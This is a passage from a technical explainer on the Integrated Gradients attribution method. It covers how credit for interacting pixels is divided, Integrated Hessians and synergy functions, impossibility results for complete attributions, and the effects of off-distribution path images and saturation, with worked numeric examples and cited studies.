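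- x₁x₂ needs both pixels. Blacking out either one lowers the output by 1, so the two effects add up to 2.
- x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ needs only one pixel. Blacking out either one changes nothing, so the effects add up to 0.
- (x₁ + x₂)/2 has no interaction. Blacking out either one lowers the output by 1/2, so the effects add up to 1.

Integrated Gradients gives each pixel 1/2 in all three models. Along the line, pixel 1's gradient rises from 0 to 1 in the first model, falls from 1 to 0 in the second, and stays at 1/2 in the third, so its average is 1/2 each time. The credits always add up to the right total, but the map doesn't show whether the pixels reinforce each other, duplicate each other or act separately.

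### The line is the same in any linear coordinates

Pixel values are only one way to describe an image. We could also describe two neighbouring pixels by their mean and half their difference. For pixel values of 0.8 and 0.2, these are 0.5 and 0.3. In the half-dimmed copy, the pixel values are 0.4 and 0.1, and the mean and half-difference also halve, to 0.25 and 0.15.

The same holds for any reversible linear description. Write it as z = Tx, where T is an invertible matrix. Multiplying each point of the path by T gives

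T(x' + α(x − x')) = z' + α(z − z')

The right-hand side is the straight line from the baseline's new description z' to the photograph's new description z. It passes through the same images at the same values of α.

The credits do change, however, if we describe the two pixels by their mean m and half their difference d. The model x₁x₂ then becomes m² − d². At pixel values 0.8 and 0.2, Integrated Gradients gives 0.08 to each pixel under the first description, and 0.25 to the mean and −0.09 to the half-difference under the second. Both pairs of credits add up to 0.16. The second form also has no interaction, because it is the sum of a term in m and a term in d. Whether a model has interactions therefore depends on the variables we use to describe its input.

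Affine scale invariance, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* defines it, guarantees unchanged attributions only when we rescale or shift each pixel separately. If we mix pixels linearly, the path is still the same straight line and the attributions still have the same sum, but the individual attributions may change.

Several researchers use this freedom to choose units. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, give credit to wavelet coefficients, which describe how an image varies at each position and scale. In a picture of an elephant, their method separates fine texture, medium-scale contours and coarse edges, even where these overlap. Because the wavelet transform is linear and reversible, their version of Integrated Gradients follows the same straight line of images as the ordinary method.

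The choice of units can matter a great deal in practice. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, studied a model that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. They computed Integrated Gradients once for moments in time and once for frequencies. Deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of moments. The switch to frequencies is linear, so the path can't explain this gap. Part of the gap probably arises because a heartbeat is concentrated in a few frequencies but spread over many moments, so deleting the top frequencies removes more of it.

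Nonlinear descriptions do produce a new path. Kechris and colleagues also allow these, including the cepstrum, which involves taking a logarithm of the signal's frequency spectrum. A logarithm changes the values along the path. If a pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.8, its brightness is 0.5 halfway along the ordinary line, but 0.4 halfway between the logarithms of its endpoints.

### Coarse structure and fine detail

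Because the line is the same in all linear coordinates, it can't introduce an object's outline before its texture. Kim and colleagues show this with singular value decomposition, which writes the difference between photograph and baseline as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern uᵢvᵢᵀ is a vertical profile multiplied by a horizontal one, and its singular value σᵢ measures its strength. With R patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest, the straight-line path for one colour channel is

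γ(α) = x' + α(σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ), with r = R

A single α multiplies the whole sum, so it scales the strongest and weakest patterns by the same factor. When α = 0.1, the image contains each pattern at 10% of its full strength.

Kim and colleagues point out that the decomposition ranks patterns by strength rather than by fineness. In natural photographs, the strongest patterns tend to be broad shapes and the weakest tend to be fine texture and noise. This is an empirical regularity, and the straight path brings in all the patterns at the same rate whether or not it holds. The components of a Fourier transform, which does sort an image by fineness, also enter together because the transform is linear. Kim and colleagues object to fine detail entering this early because they expect it to cause erratic gradients, so their spectral method brings in the strongest patterns first.

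### Three separate questions

Dependence, interaction and speed are separate questions, though criticisms of the straight line often conflate them. A method can change how it treats one without changing the others. Causal integrated gradients accounts for dependence when it assigns credit, but its images stay on the straight line, so the pixels still move at the same rate. Guided Integrated Gradients moves some pixels before others, but it chooses them by the size of their gradients, without using information about which pixels depend on each other.

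| Question | Answer for Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Does the path respect dependence between pixels? | Not in general. It uses only the two endpoint images. Exact linear relations survive if both endpoints satisfy them. |
| Does the attribution map show interactions? | No. Interactions affect the credits, but models with very different interactions can produce the same map. |
| Do all pixels move at one rate? | Yes, as a fraction of each pixel's own distance. The same is true of any linear combination of pixels, including coarse and fine patterns. |

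## How credit for combinations of pixels is divided

An attribution map has one number per pixel, so when part of a model's output comes from several pixels in combination, Integrated Gradients has to divide that part among them. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) derives the rule for models with a Taylor series, which writes a smooth function as a sum of terms such as 3x₁ or 5x₁²x₂. Integrated Gradients gives a pixel the whole of any term in which it appears alone, and divides a term containing several pixels among them in proportion to their exponents.

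### The exponent rule

Take a black baseline and a term x₁^k₁ · x₂^k₂ · …, and write K for the sum of the exponents. Pixel i gets kᵢ/K of the term's value. At the input (1, 1), the path consists of the points (α, α), which makes two cases easy to check:

- In x₁x₂, pixel 1's gradient is x₂, which equals α on the path and averages 1/2. Pixel 2's gradient is x₁, with the same average. Each pixel gets 1/2.
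- In x₁²x₂, pixel 1's gradient is 2x₁x₂, or 2α², which averages 2/3. Pixel 2's gradient is x₁², or α², which averages 1/3.

In x₁²x₂, pixel 1 gains credit twice as fast as pixel 2 throughout the path. More generally, when all the pixels have reached a fraction α of their final brightness, the term has reached α^K of its final value, where K is the sum of the exponents, and each further step adds credit in the ratio k₁ : k₂ : …. This ratio stays constant, so the final credits have it too, however bright the pixels are in the photograph. With a nonzero baseline, the same rule applies to powers of the pixels' differences from their baseline values.

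Deng and colleagues illustrate the rule with the model x₁ + x₂² + x₃³ + x₁x₂ + x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂x₃². At (1, 1, 1) each term equals 1, so the output is 6. Pixel 1 gets 1 + 1/2 + 2/3 + 1/4, or about 2.42. Pixel 2 gets about 2.08 and pixel 3 gets 1.5.

The rule also explains the credits of 16 and 48 in the earlier proportionality example, (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3). The cube expands to x₁³ + 3x₁²x₂ + 3x₁x₂² + x₂³, and the four terms equal 1, 9, 27 and 27. Pixel 1 gets all of the first term, two thirds of the second and one third of the third, for a total of 1 + 6 + 9 = 16. Shapley-Shubik splits both mixed terms in half, so pixel 1 gets 1 + 4.5 + 13.5 = 19.

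Exponents are a debatable basis for dividing credit. In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) consider x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at the input (2, 2). Integrated Gradients gives pixel 1 100/101 of the credit, which they find more equitable than Shapley-Shubik's equal split. The exponents measure how steeply the output responds to each pixel, but the model needs both pixels equally, because the output falls to zero if either goes black.

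*Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two methods agree, for any baseline, on products in which every exponent is 1. They differ on x₁x₂². Feng and colleagues found the differences modest in simulations with small neural networks and up to eight inputs.

Networks built from ReLU have no Taylor series at their kinks, so ReLU is usually replaced with softplus, a smooth curve that follows it closely. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* that the credits for the smoothed network approach those for the original as the curve gets sharper, provided the path does not run along a kink. The exponent rule therefore also describes ReLU networks, as a limit.

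### What the shares hide

Splitting the credit loses information about how the pixels interact. As the previous section showed, x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 get the same map at (1, 1), although the pixels interact only in the first function.

A map can also be blank when both pixels matter. The exclusive-or function outputs 1 when exactly one of two pixels is bright, and 0 when both are bright or both are black. One formula for it is

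F = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

At (1, 1), pixel 1 gets 1 from the term x₁ and −1 from its half of −2x₁x₂, for a total of 0. Pixel 2 also gets 0, yet blacking out either pixel raises the output from 0 to 1. Along the path, pixel 1's gradient is 1 − 2α, so brightening it raises the output during the first half and lowers it by the same amount during the second.

Both results follow from two axioms, not from the straight line specifically. Symmetry preservation requires equal credits because the two pixels play the same role in each model and have equal values, and completeness fixes the sum of the credits. Any method that satisfies both axioms must give (1/2, 1/2) for the product and the average, and (0, 0) for the exclusive-or function. A different path could reveal the difference only by giving interchangeable pixels unequal credit.

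### How the split depends on the path

As shown in the case for symmetry preservation, the credits for x₁x₂ are (0, 1) if pixel 1 brightens fully before pixel 2. In the opposite order, they are (1, 0). For the exclusive-or function, brightening pixel 1 first gives (1, −1), and brightening pixel 2 first gives (−1, 1). The exclusive-or maps are no longer blank, but their signs depend entirely on an arbitrary choice of order.

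With two pixels, we can calculate exactly how much the choice of path changes each pixel's credit. Lerma and Lucas draw two paths in the square of possible pixel values. If the paths meet only at their ends, pixel 1's credits on them differ by the integral of the mixed second derivative, ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂, over the area between them. This derivative measures how fast pixel 1's gradient changes as pixel 2 brightens. For x₁x₂ it is 1 everywhere, and the area between the diagonal and the path that brightens pixel 1 first is 1/2, so pixel 1's credit drops from 1/2 on the diagonal to 0 on the other path.

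In an additive model, the mixed derivatives between pixels are zero, so every path gives the same attributions. When pixels interact, the path determines how credit for the interaction is divided among them, and attributions from different paths can differ more when the interaction is strong.

### Integrated Hessians

Some methods report the interactions themselves instead of dividing them among single pixels. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from the fact that a pixel's credit is itself a function of the image. They apply Integrated Gradients a second time, to that function, and so divide pixel i's credit among all the pixels that influenced it. They call the method Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. For two different pixels i and j, the entry is

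Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)(xⱼ − x'ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × [∂²F(x' + αβ(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ] dα dβ

The method takes second derivatives at the images x' + αβ(x − x'), which all lie on the same straight line as before. The diagonal entry Γᵢᵢ uses pixel i's own second derivative plus a term with its first derivative. Each pixel's row in the table adds up to its Integrated Gradients credit, and the whole table adds up to F(x) − F(x').

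With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives pixel 1 a credit of x₁x₂/2 for the model x₁x₂. Applying the method again, to this credit, gives 1/4 to each pixel at (1, 1). Pixel 2's credit splits the same way, so all four entries in the table of splits are 1/4. For the model (x₁ + x₂)/2, pixel 1's credit is x₁/2, which depends only on pixel 1, and pixel 2's credit likewise depends only on pixel 2. The diagonal entries are therefore 1/2 and the others are 0. The tables differ even though both models have the same attribution map at (1, 1), with 1/2 for each pixel.

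Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients and Integrated Hessians on a neural network that computes exclusive-or. Integrated Gradients gave the same blank map when both inputs were on as when both were off. Integrated Hessians gave a negative interaction when both were on. The simpler approach of taking the Hessian only at the input fails because the network is saturated at all four input combinations, so its second derivatives there are zero.

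ReLU networks need smoothing before the method can work. They are linear between kinks, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and the interactions come entirely from the kinks. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus when they compute the explanation, without retraining the network. A smoother softplus needs fewer points for an accurate integral but follows the original network less closely. The researchers usually needed fewer than 300 points, and often about 50.

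The size of the table is a more serious obstacle for images, since a 100 by 100 image has almost 50 million distinct pairs of pixels. The method was practical on the networks Janizek and colleagues timed, which had at most 500 inputs. By contrast, they estimated that a sampling version of the Shapley Interaction Index, a rival method from game theory, would take 1,000 hours for a network with 1,000 inputs.

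Testing accuracy required synthetic data with known interactions. Deleting two features from an input removes their separate effects along with their interaction, so it can't show whether a method has found the interaction. The labels in the synthetic data were built from 20 pairwise interactions among ten features. The interactions that each method ranked highest were then scrambled, and the network was retrained. Integrated Hessians did about as well as the sampled Shapley index and better than the other methods.

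A smaller test with five features compared each method's ranking of the interactions with the true ranking for individual inputs. When the label was a sum of products, the rank correlation was 0.991 for Integrated Hessians, 0.992 for the Shapley index and 0.008 for the Hessian at the input. When the label was built from minimum and maximum functions, which have kinks, the correlations were 0.313, 0.271 and −0.086. Even the best method therefore ranked the interactions behind a single output poorly when the functions had kinks. The features in both experiments were statistically independent, so neither shows how the methods behave when features depend on each other.

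The examples from language are easier to judge by eye. In the sentence "this movie was not bad", a large language network that classified the review as positive had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A smaller network that got the review wrong mostly had negative interactions. In strings of insults such as "bad, terrible, awful", the words interacted positively because the score was already close to its minimum, so each extra insult lowered it by less than it would have alone.

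Janizek and colleagues caution that such interactions are causal only with respect to the model. A network trained on correlated features may rely on a relation that plays no part in the process that generated the data, and that relation will still appear in the table.

### Synergy functions

For x₁x₂, half of the total lies on the diagonal, which Janizek and colleagues interpret as the pixels' main effects, meaning what remains after subtracting their interactions. But neither pixel has any effect on x₁x₂ while the other is black. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat this mismatch as a defect and set out to define a pure interaction before it is divided.

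Their answer is the synergy function. A pixel's own synergy is the change in output when it alone moves from its baseline value to its final value. The synergy of a pair is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting both separate effects:

φ₁₂ = F(x₁, x₂) − F(x₁, x'₂) − F(x'₁, x₂) + F(x'₁, x'₂)

For larger groups, we subtract the synergies of all the smaller groups inside them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that this is the only complete account of a model's interactions that satisfies four conditions. The synergies must add up to the change in output. A group that contains an unused pixel must get zero. A group must also get zero if changing its pixels' values has no effect while all the other pixels stay at the baseline. Finally, adding a model in which a group has no interaction must not change that group's result.

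The pair's synergy also equals pixel 1's credit when it brightens last minus its credit when it brightens first. For x₁x₂, these credits are 1 and 0, so the synergy is 1. For the exclusive-or function, they are −1 and 1, so the synergy is −2. The table compares the three kinds of account at (1, 1) with a black baseline.

| Model | Integrated Gradients, each pixel | Integrated Hessians, each diagonal entry | Integrated Hessians, each off-diagonal entry | Synergy of each single pixel | Synergy of the pair |
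|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 1 | −1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1 | −2 |

Integrated Hessians gets the sign of every interaction right here, but it moves half of each product onto the diagonal. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's augmented version assigns each synergy of a single pixel or pair directly to that pixel or pair, and uses Integrated Hessians only for terms with three or more pixels. They also propose Sum of Powers, which divides the credit for such terms among pairs only. For x₁x₂x₃² at (1, 1, 1), it gives 1/4 to the pair of pixels 1 and 2, and 3/8 to each pair that includes pixel 3. The augmented version leaves 3/8 of the same term with single pixels. They doubt that any one scheme is best. Sum of Powers suits a search for strong pairs, and a scheme that spreads credit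 over groups of every size suits a general survey.

Synergies depend on the baseline, because the baseline defines what it means for a pixel to be absent. If the baseline for x₁x₂ is grey, at (0.5, 0.5), the output rises by 0.75 on the way to (1, 1). Raising each pixel alone adds 0.25, which leaves 0.25 for the pair's synergy. Interaction therefore accounts for a third of the change, whereas it accounted for the whole output when the baseline was black.

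### Interactions in image models

Photographs are hard for all of these methods because the relevant groups of pixels are large. With a black baseline, the synergy of a pair of pixels is computed from images in which at most those two pixels are lit. A classifier presumably scores such images much like a black one, so nearly all of its score for a real photograph would belong to groups of many pixels. A 100 by 100 image has 2 to the power of 10,000 groups, far too many to list.

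*H-Sets* (2026) looks for a manageable selection of pixel groups. It uses the Hessian at the input to find sets of pixels that interact in an image classifier, then gives each set a joint score that combines directional gradients with Harsanyi dividends, the forerunner of synergy functions for inputs that are either present or absent. The paper rejects Integrated Hessians because they take too much computation and Shapley-type indices because they are impractical at image scale. The objection that Janizek and colleagues raised may apply to its detection step, since a Hessian at the input can vanish where a network has saturated. The paper also says that ordinary attribution methods ignore interactions. This is too strong for Integrated Gradients, whose map includes the interactions in a form that nobody can separate afterwards.

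In models that score how well a picture matches a caption, the interesting interactions are between parts of the picture and words in the caption. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) measures these interactions with an index from game theory. It mentions parallel work by Möller and colleagues, who adapted Integrated Hessians to such models by computing only the interactions between picture and text. Leaving out pairs within the picture and within the caption makes the table of interactions much smaller.

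### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

The blank map for exclusive-or shows that zero credit doesn't mean a pixel is irrelevant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves much more broadly that, for a wide class of models, a user can't infer anything from a pixel's credit about how the model would respond if that pixel changed somewhat and the rest of the image stayed the same.

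The theorem applies to methods that satisfy completeness and a weak form of linearity, under which a feature's credit in an additive model depends only on its own term. It also makes two assumptions about the setting:

- The baseline value of the pixel lies outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. A black baseline meets this condition for a bright pixel but not for a nearly black one.
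- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks can do this.

Under these assumptions, we can choose any behaviour near the input and any number, and some model in the class will have that behaviour and give the pixel exactly that credit. A small example shows how. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.8, the baseline is 0, and we want to know what happens between 0.7 and 0.9. Consider three models that use only this pixel:

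- The flat model always outputs 0.8.
- The bent model falls steadily from 0.8 at black to 0.7 at brightness 0.7, and from there on outputs the brightness itself.
- The straight model outputs the brightness everywhere.

Completeness gives the pixel a credit of 0 in both the flat and bent models, although only the bent model responds to small changes. The bent and straight models behave identically between 0.7 and 0.9, but the pixel's credit is 0 in the bent model and 0.8 in the straight one.

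Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence as a limit on statistical tests. A user may want to distinguish between two behaviours, such as a score that rises with the pixel and one that stays flat. If a test uses only the attributions, its worst-case probabilities of being right under each behaviour add up to at most 1, a total that a coin flip also achieves.

The problem comes from completeness, which ties the credit to a distant baseline when the question is about the neighbourhood of the input. The argument doesn't rely on dependence between pixels, and it doesn't rely on interaction either, since each of the three example models uses a single pixel. Changing the path doesn't help, because every path gives the same credits in an additive model, even a path that adapts to the model. The theorem therefore applies to all complete path methods.

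People do draw the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and credit might be more reliable for a trained network than for the flat and bent models. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this with the simple models axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a bell curve. For suitable baselines, the credit at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time.

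Second, they trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction or the size of the change in the network's output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular Shapley method, predicted these about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, the plain gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better.

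On the image data, every method, including the plain gradient, performed close to guessing, so these experiments can't show that completeness was at fault. Also, few users of attribution maps would ask about changing one pixel in a photograph, although the theorem extends to groups of pixels.

The credits are still meaningful despite the theorem. They divide up the difference between the photograph and the baseline, as Sundararajan and colleagues designed them to do. In a linear model, they also correctly predict the effect of any change. The plain gradient reliably predicts the effect of very small changes, despite its failure under saturation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about dependence, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

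For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs and observing the result. For example, about 20,000 runs can test whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a classifier whose output can't change faster than its input. This test would detect a 1% effect from a 5% change in the pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the same guarantee is impractical for a region as large as a wheel.

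## What the model is shown along the line

Integrated Gradients computes gradients at artificial images along the line, and training does little to constrain how a model responds to them. The pixel credits can therefore add up to the correct total and still depend on these poorly constrained responses.

### Two models that agree on every real image

Suppose that two pixels always add up to 1 in the data, so that one is dark when the other is bright. Consider two models:

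- Model A is x₁.
- Model B is x₁ + 8x₂(1 − x₁ − x₂).

The bracket in model B is zero for every real image, so both models output x₁ and no test on real images can tell them apart.

Now take the image (0.75, 0.25) and a black baseline. On the path (0.75α, 0.25α) the two pixels add up to α, so every image before the last one breaks the rule. Model A's gradient is (1, 0) throughout, and its map is (0.75, 0). For model B:

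- Pixel 1's gradient is 1 − 8x₂, or 1 − 2α on the path. This averages 0, so pixel 1 gets 0.
- Pixel 2's gradient is 8(1 − x₁ − 2x₂), or 8 − 10α on the path. This averages 3 and the pixel moves 0.25, so pixel 2 gets 0.75.

Both maps satisfy completeness, but they assign all the attribution to opposite pixels. Each accurately describes its own model along the line. At the halfway point, model A outputs 0.375 and model B outputs 0.875. But someone who wants to know how the models behave on photographs gets an answer that depends on images outside the data.

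If the pixels were independent and every combination of values occurred, two continuous models that agreed on all the data would agree everywhere, and implementation invariance would give them the same credits. Bilodeau and colleagues construct models that agree near one input but get different credits. When pixels are dependent, models can agree on a whole dataset and still get different credits.

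The two models' maps still differ with a realistic baseline. The baseline (0.5, 0.5) follows the rule, and so does every image between it and (0.75, 0.25), but model A's map is now (0.25, 0) and model B's is (−0.5, 0.75). This is because a pixel's gradient measures the effect of changing that pixel alone, which never happens in this data. The data only determine how the output changes when one pixel brightens and the other darkens by the same amount.

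Training can affect how a model responds to other changes. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, studied image models trained to resist small disturbances. These models respond less to changes that lead away from real images than to changes from one real image to another, and their gradients lie approximately in the directions in which real images vary. In the two-pixel data, the model (1 + x₁ − x₂)/2 behaves this way. It also outputs x₁ for every real image, but its output doesn't change when both pixels brighten equally.

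### How unusual the intermediate images are

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that the images on the line would belong to the training distribution only under a strange assumption of convexity. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. Photographs don't form a convex set, because the image halfway between two photographs is a double exposure.

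The baseline determines what kind of unusual image the model receives. The article compares several alternatives to black, each with its own drawback:

| Baseline | Image halfway along the line | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black | A dimmed copy | Black pixels get no credit |
| The most distant valid image | Pixels at 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.4 and 0.6, which reverses their contrast | The baseline contains a lot of information about the photograph |
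| A blurred copy | A partly blurred copy | Pixels that resemble their neighbours may get less credit |
| Uniform random noise | The photograph mixed with noise | Pixels that happen to match the noise get almost no credit |
| Photographs from the training set, averaged over many | Double exposures | The average needs more samples to settle |

The article also considers baselines that add random noise to each pixel separately. This noise breaks the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so the network can no longer use one pixel as a proxy for a whole group. The article suggests this may be why SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of an image, produces smooth maps.

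No baseline is best for every kind of image. *Guided Integrated Gradients* scored maps by how well they picked out regions people had marked, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Averaging over two random baselines instead of using a black one raised the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.655 to 0.689 for an Inception network on ordinary photographs, but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.791 on retina images.

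*Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) proposes a baseline that differs from the photograph by some minimum amount at every pixel but gets nearly the same output. The baseline is meant to stay in a region where the network applies the same weights as it does to the photograph. Because the two outputs are nearly equal, completeness makes the credits add up to almost zero, so the map no longer divides up the score.

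Dimmed copies are probably among the milder cases. Sundararajan and colleagues compared an Inception network's internal activity for dimmed copies and full photographs, using 30 random images. Once α passed 0.6, the pattern of activity in the deepest Inception layer was nearly the same as for the full photograph, with a cosine distance below 0.01. Cosine distance ignores the overall strength of the activity.

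The most direct measurements of how far a straight line strays from the data come from genetics. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) studies a network that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. A person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and the network turns each count into a list of learned numbers. The paper compares the straight line between two people's lists with a path that passes through the genotypes of other people in the study.

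| Measurement | Straight line | Route through observed genotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Improbability of the genotypes along the path (negative log-likelihood) | 41.7 | 12.3 |
| Average size of the gradient | 2.81 | 1.12 |
| Variance of the gradient from step to step | 0.87 | 0.09 |

The two paths ranked the variants differently, with a rank correlation of 0.41. This doesn't prove that the straight line's ranking was worse, but the researchers also ran a simulation in which they chose the 30 variants that mattered. When the variants' effects added up without interacting, the two paths found those variants about equally well, scoring 0.61 and 0.62 out of 1 with 2,000 simulated people. When the effects included interactions, the straight line scored 0.31 and the other path 0.57. This is expected, because the choice of path affects the credits only when there are interactions.

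### Large gradients where the output is flat

A model's gradient can be large even while its output stays constant along the path. For example, the model 2x₁ − x₂ has a gradient of (2, −1) everywhere. With a black baseline and the input (0.5, 1), the path is (0.5α, α), and the output is zero at every point on it. Integrated gradients still gives pixel 1 a credit of 1 and pixel 2 a credit of −1. These credits sum to zero because the gradient is perpendicular to the path, but both still appear in the attribution map.

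These credits are correct because pixel 1 raises the output and pixel 2 lowers it. In image classifiers, however, credits like these may build up on pixels that have nothing to do with the label.

In 2021, *Guided Integrated Gradients* reported signs of such a build-up. On the line from black to one photograph, the output hardly changed between α = 0.3 and α = 1, but the norm of the gradient (its overall size) stayed high, at about ten times the rate at which the output changed along the path. The paper's explanation is that images very close to the line can score much higher or lower than images on it.

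The paper compared the gradients at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with those at all the other steps for a photograph of a house finch, and found that they were correlated. The same irrelevant pixels can therefore keep gaining credit of the same sign, whereas stray gradients that pointed in a new direction at every step would mostly cancel.

Each of those plots is for a single photograph. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, had already measured the effect on 2,500 photographs. They split the line where the output first passes 90% of its total rise, and computed the credits from the early and late parts separately. In the table, a similarity of 1 means two maps have the same pattern.

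| Network | Average α at the split | Size of late credits relative to early ones | Similarity of full map to early part | Similarity of full map to late part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

In Inception-v3, the late part covers 72% of the line on average. Its credits dominate the map, even though they add up to only 10% of the total. Individual gradients are smaller than during the rise, but the late part has many more of them. The early and late maps have a similarity of only 0.26.

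The early credits also seem more useful. Miglani and colleagues removed the pixels with the most credit and, separately, those with the least, then measured the gap between the two score curves. For Inception-v3, the gap was 0.28 with the early credits, 0.25 with the full map and 0.16 with the late credits. The late credits therefore contain some information, but adding them to the early ones made the ranking worse. The late credits also changed more when the researchers added slight noise to the photograph.

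These results are for the logit, the raw score that a classifier converts to a probability. The gradient of the probability p is the logit's gradient multiplied by p(1 − p), ignoring terms from the other labels. At p = 0.99 this factor is about 0.01, so the late gradients almost vanish. At p = 0.4, where TensorFlow's fireboat ended up, it is 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. Explaining the probability instead of the logit therefore reduces the build-up only for confident predictions.

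### Three causes of noisy maps

Researchers often call speckled maps noisy without separating the possible causes, though *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) lists several, including badly behaved regions on the path, saturation and numerical error. For the independence assumption, the important distinction is among off-distribution images, steep gradients across the path, and coarse numerical integration.

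The error from using too few integration steps is unrelated to independence. For a smooth model, Niwarthana and colleagues give an upper limit on this error that halves when the number of steps doubles. The limit also depends on how fast the gradient changes, and realistic images don't guarantee a smaller error. In their measurements at 50 steps, the credits missed the correct total by 0.011 on the straight line and 0.008 on the route through observed genotypes. Errors this similar are unlikely to explain why the two rankings differed so much, although the total is only a weak check on the credits of single features.

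Steep gradients across the path come from the model and can occur even if the pixels are independent, as in 2x₁ − x₂. The straight line encounters them because it is set without using the model, whereas Guided Integrated Gradients uses the model to choose its path. Dependence in the data may contribute indirectly, because training has little direct influence on the separate gradients of pixels that never change separately in real images.

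Off-distribution images are the one cause of speckle that results from the path treating pixels as independent. The line from black breaks the rule x₁ + x₂ = 1 because each pixel changes without regard to the other. But these images are probably not the main cause of speckle. Miglani and colleagues found that the late part of the line, where the images look most like the photograph, gave the noisier map. If unrealistic images were the main cause, the dark early part should have given the noisier map. The danger from off-distribution images is closer to what happens with models A and B, where the map can look clean and still credit a pixel for reasons that no photograph would reveal.

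Some methods deal with steep gradients without changing the path. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, argue that the part of each step perpendicular to the gradient contributes only noise, since it leaves the output unchanged. They divide the change in output at each step among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. In the model 2x₁ − x₂ above, the output never changes, so both pixels get zero, even though their original credits were correct. Squaring also gives all the credits from a single step the same sign, even if some pixels raised the score and others lowered it.

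Yang and colleagues report large improvements from IDGI across 11 image classifiers. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) found that IDGI did not improve every combination of network and method, and that it is more sensitive to the step size than the methods it modifies.

Interaction between pixels is also easy to mistake for noise. *Guided Integrated Gradients* tests for noise by following straight lines from a photograph through two random points and back to the photograph. The paper argues that every pixel's credit for this round trip should be zero, since each route and its reverse cancel. Over 10,000 trips, the average squared error of Integrated Gradients was roughly four to five times that of Guided Integrated Gradients.

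But the smooth model x₁x₂ also fails this test. On a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1) and straight back to (0, 0), pixel 1 gets −1/2 and pixel 2 gets 1/2. The test therefore measures how much the credits depend on the path, and both ordinary interaction between pixels and stray gradients can cause that dependence.

### Reweighting the points on the line

Another response is to keep the line but give some of its points more weight than others. Miglani and colleagues do this by using only the early part, which leaves out 10% of the total. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to points nearer the photograph. It chooses baselines at random along the line from x' to x, runs Integrated Gradients from each one to the photograph, and averages the results.

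A gradient at position α counts only for baselines that lie before α. If the baselines are spread evenly, that is a fraction α of them, so the average is

PSIGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α × [∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Software can compute this directly, at the same cost as Integrated Gradients and without drawing any random baselines.

The method does not satisfy completeness. Its credits add up to F(x) minus the model's average output along the line, which can be much less than the usual total. Suppose the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 by α = 0.3 and then stays flat. The average output is 0.85, so the credits add up to 0.15. The rise gets an average weight of 0.15, while the flat part, where stray gradients can build up, gets 0.65.

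In return, Kamalov and colleagues prove that the variance caused by noise in the gradients falls to one third. They model each gradient as a signal plus random noise that is uncorrelated between points. Weighting the gradients by α then multiplies the variance by the average of α², which is 1/3. In simulations with three simple functions and artificial noise of exactly this kind, the variance fell to between 33% and 34% of its original value.

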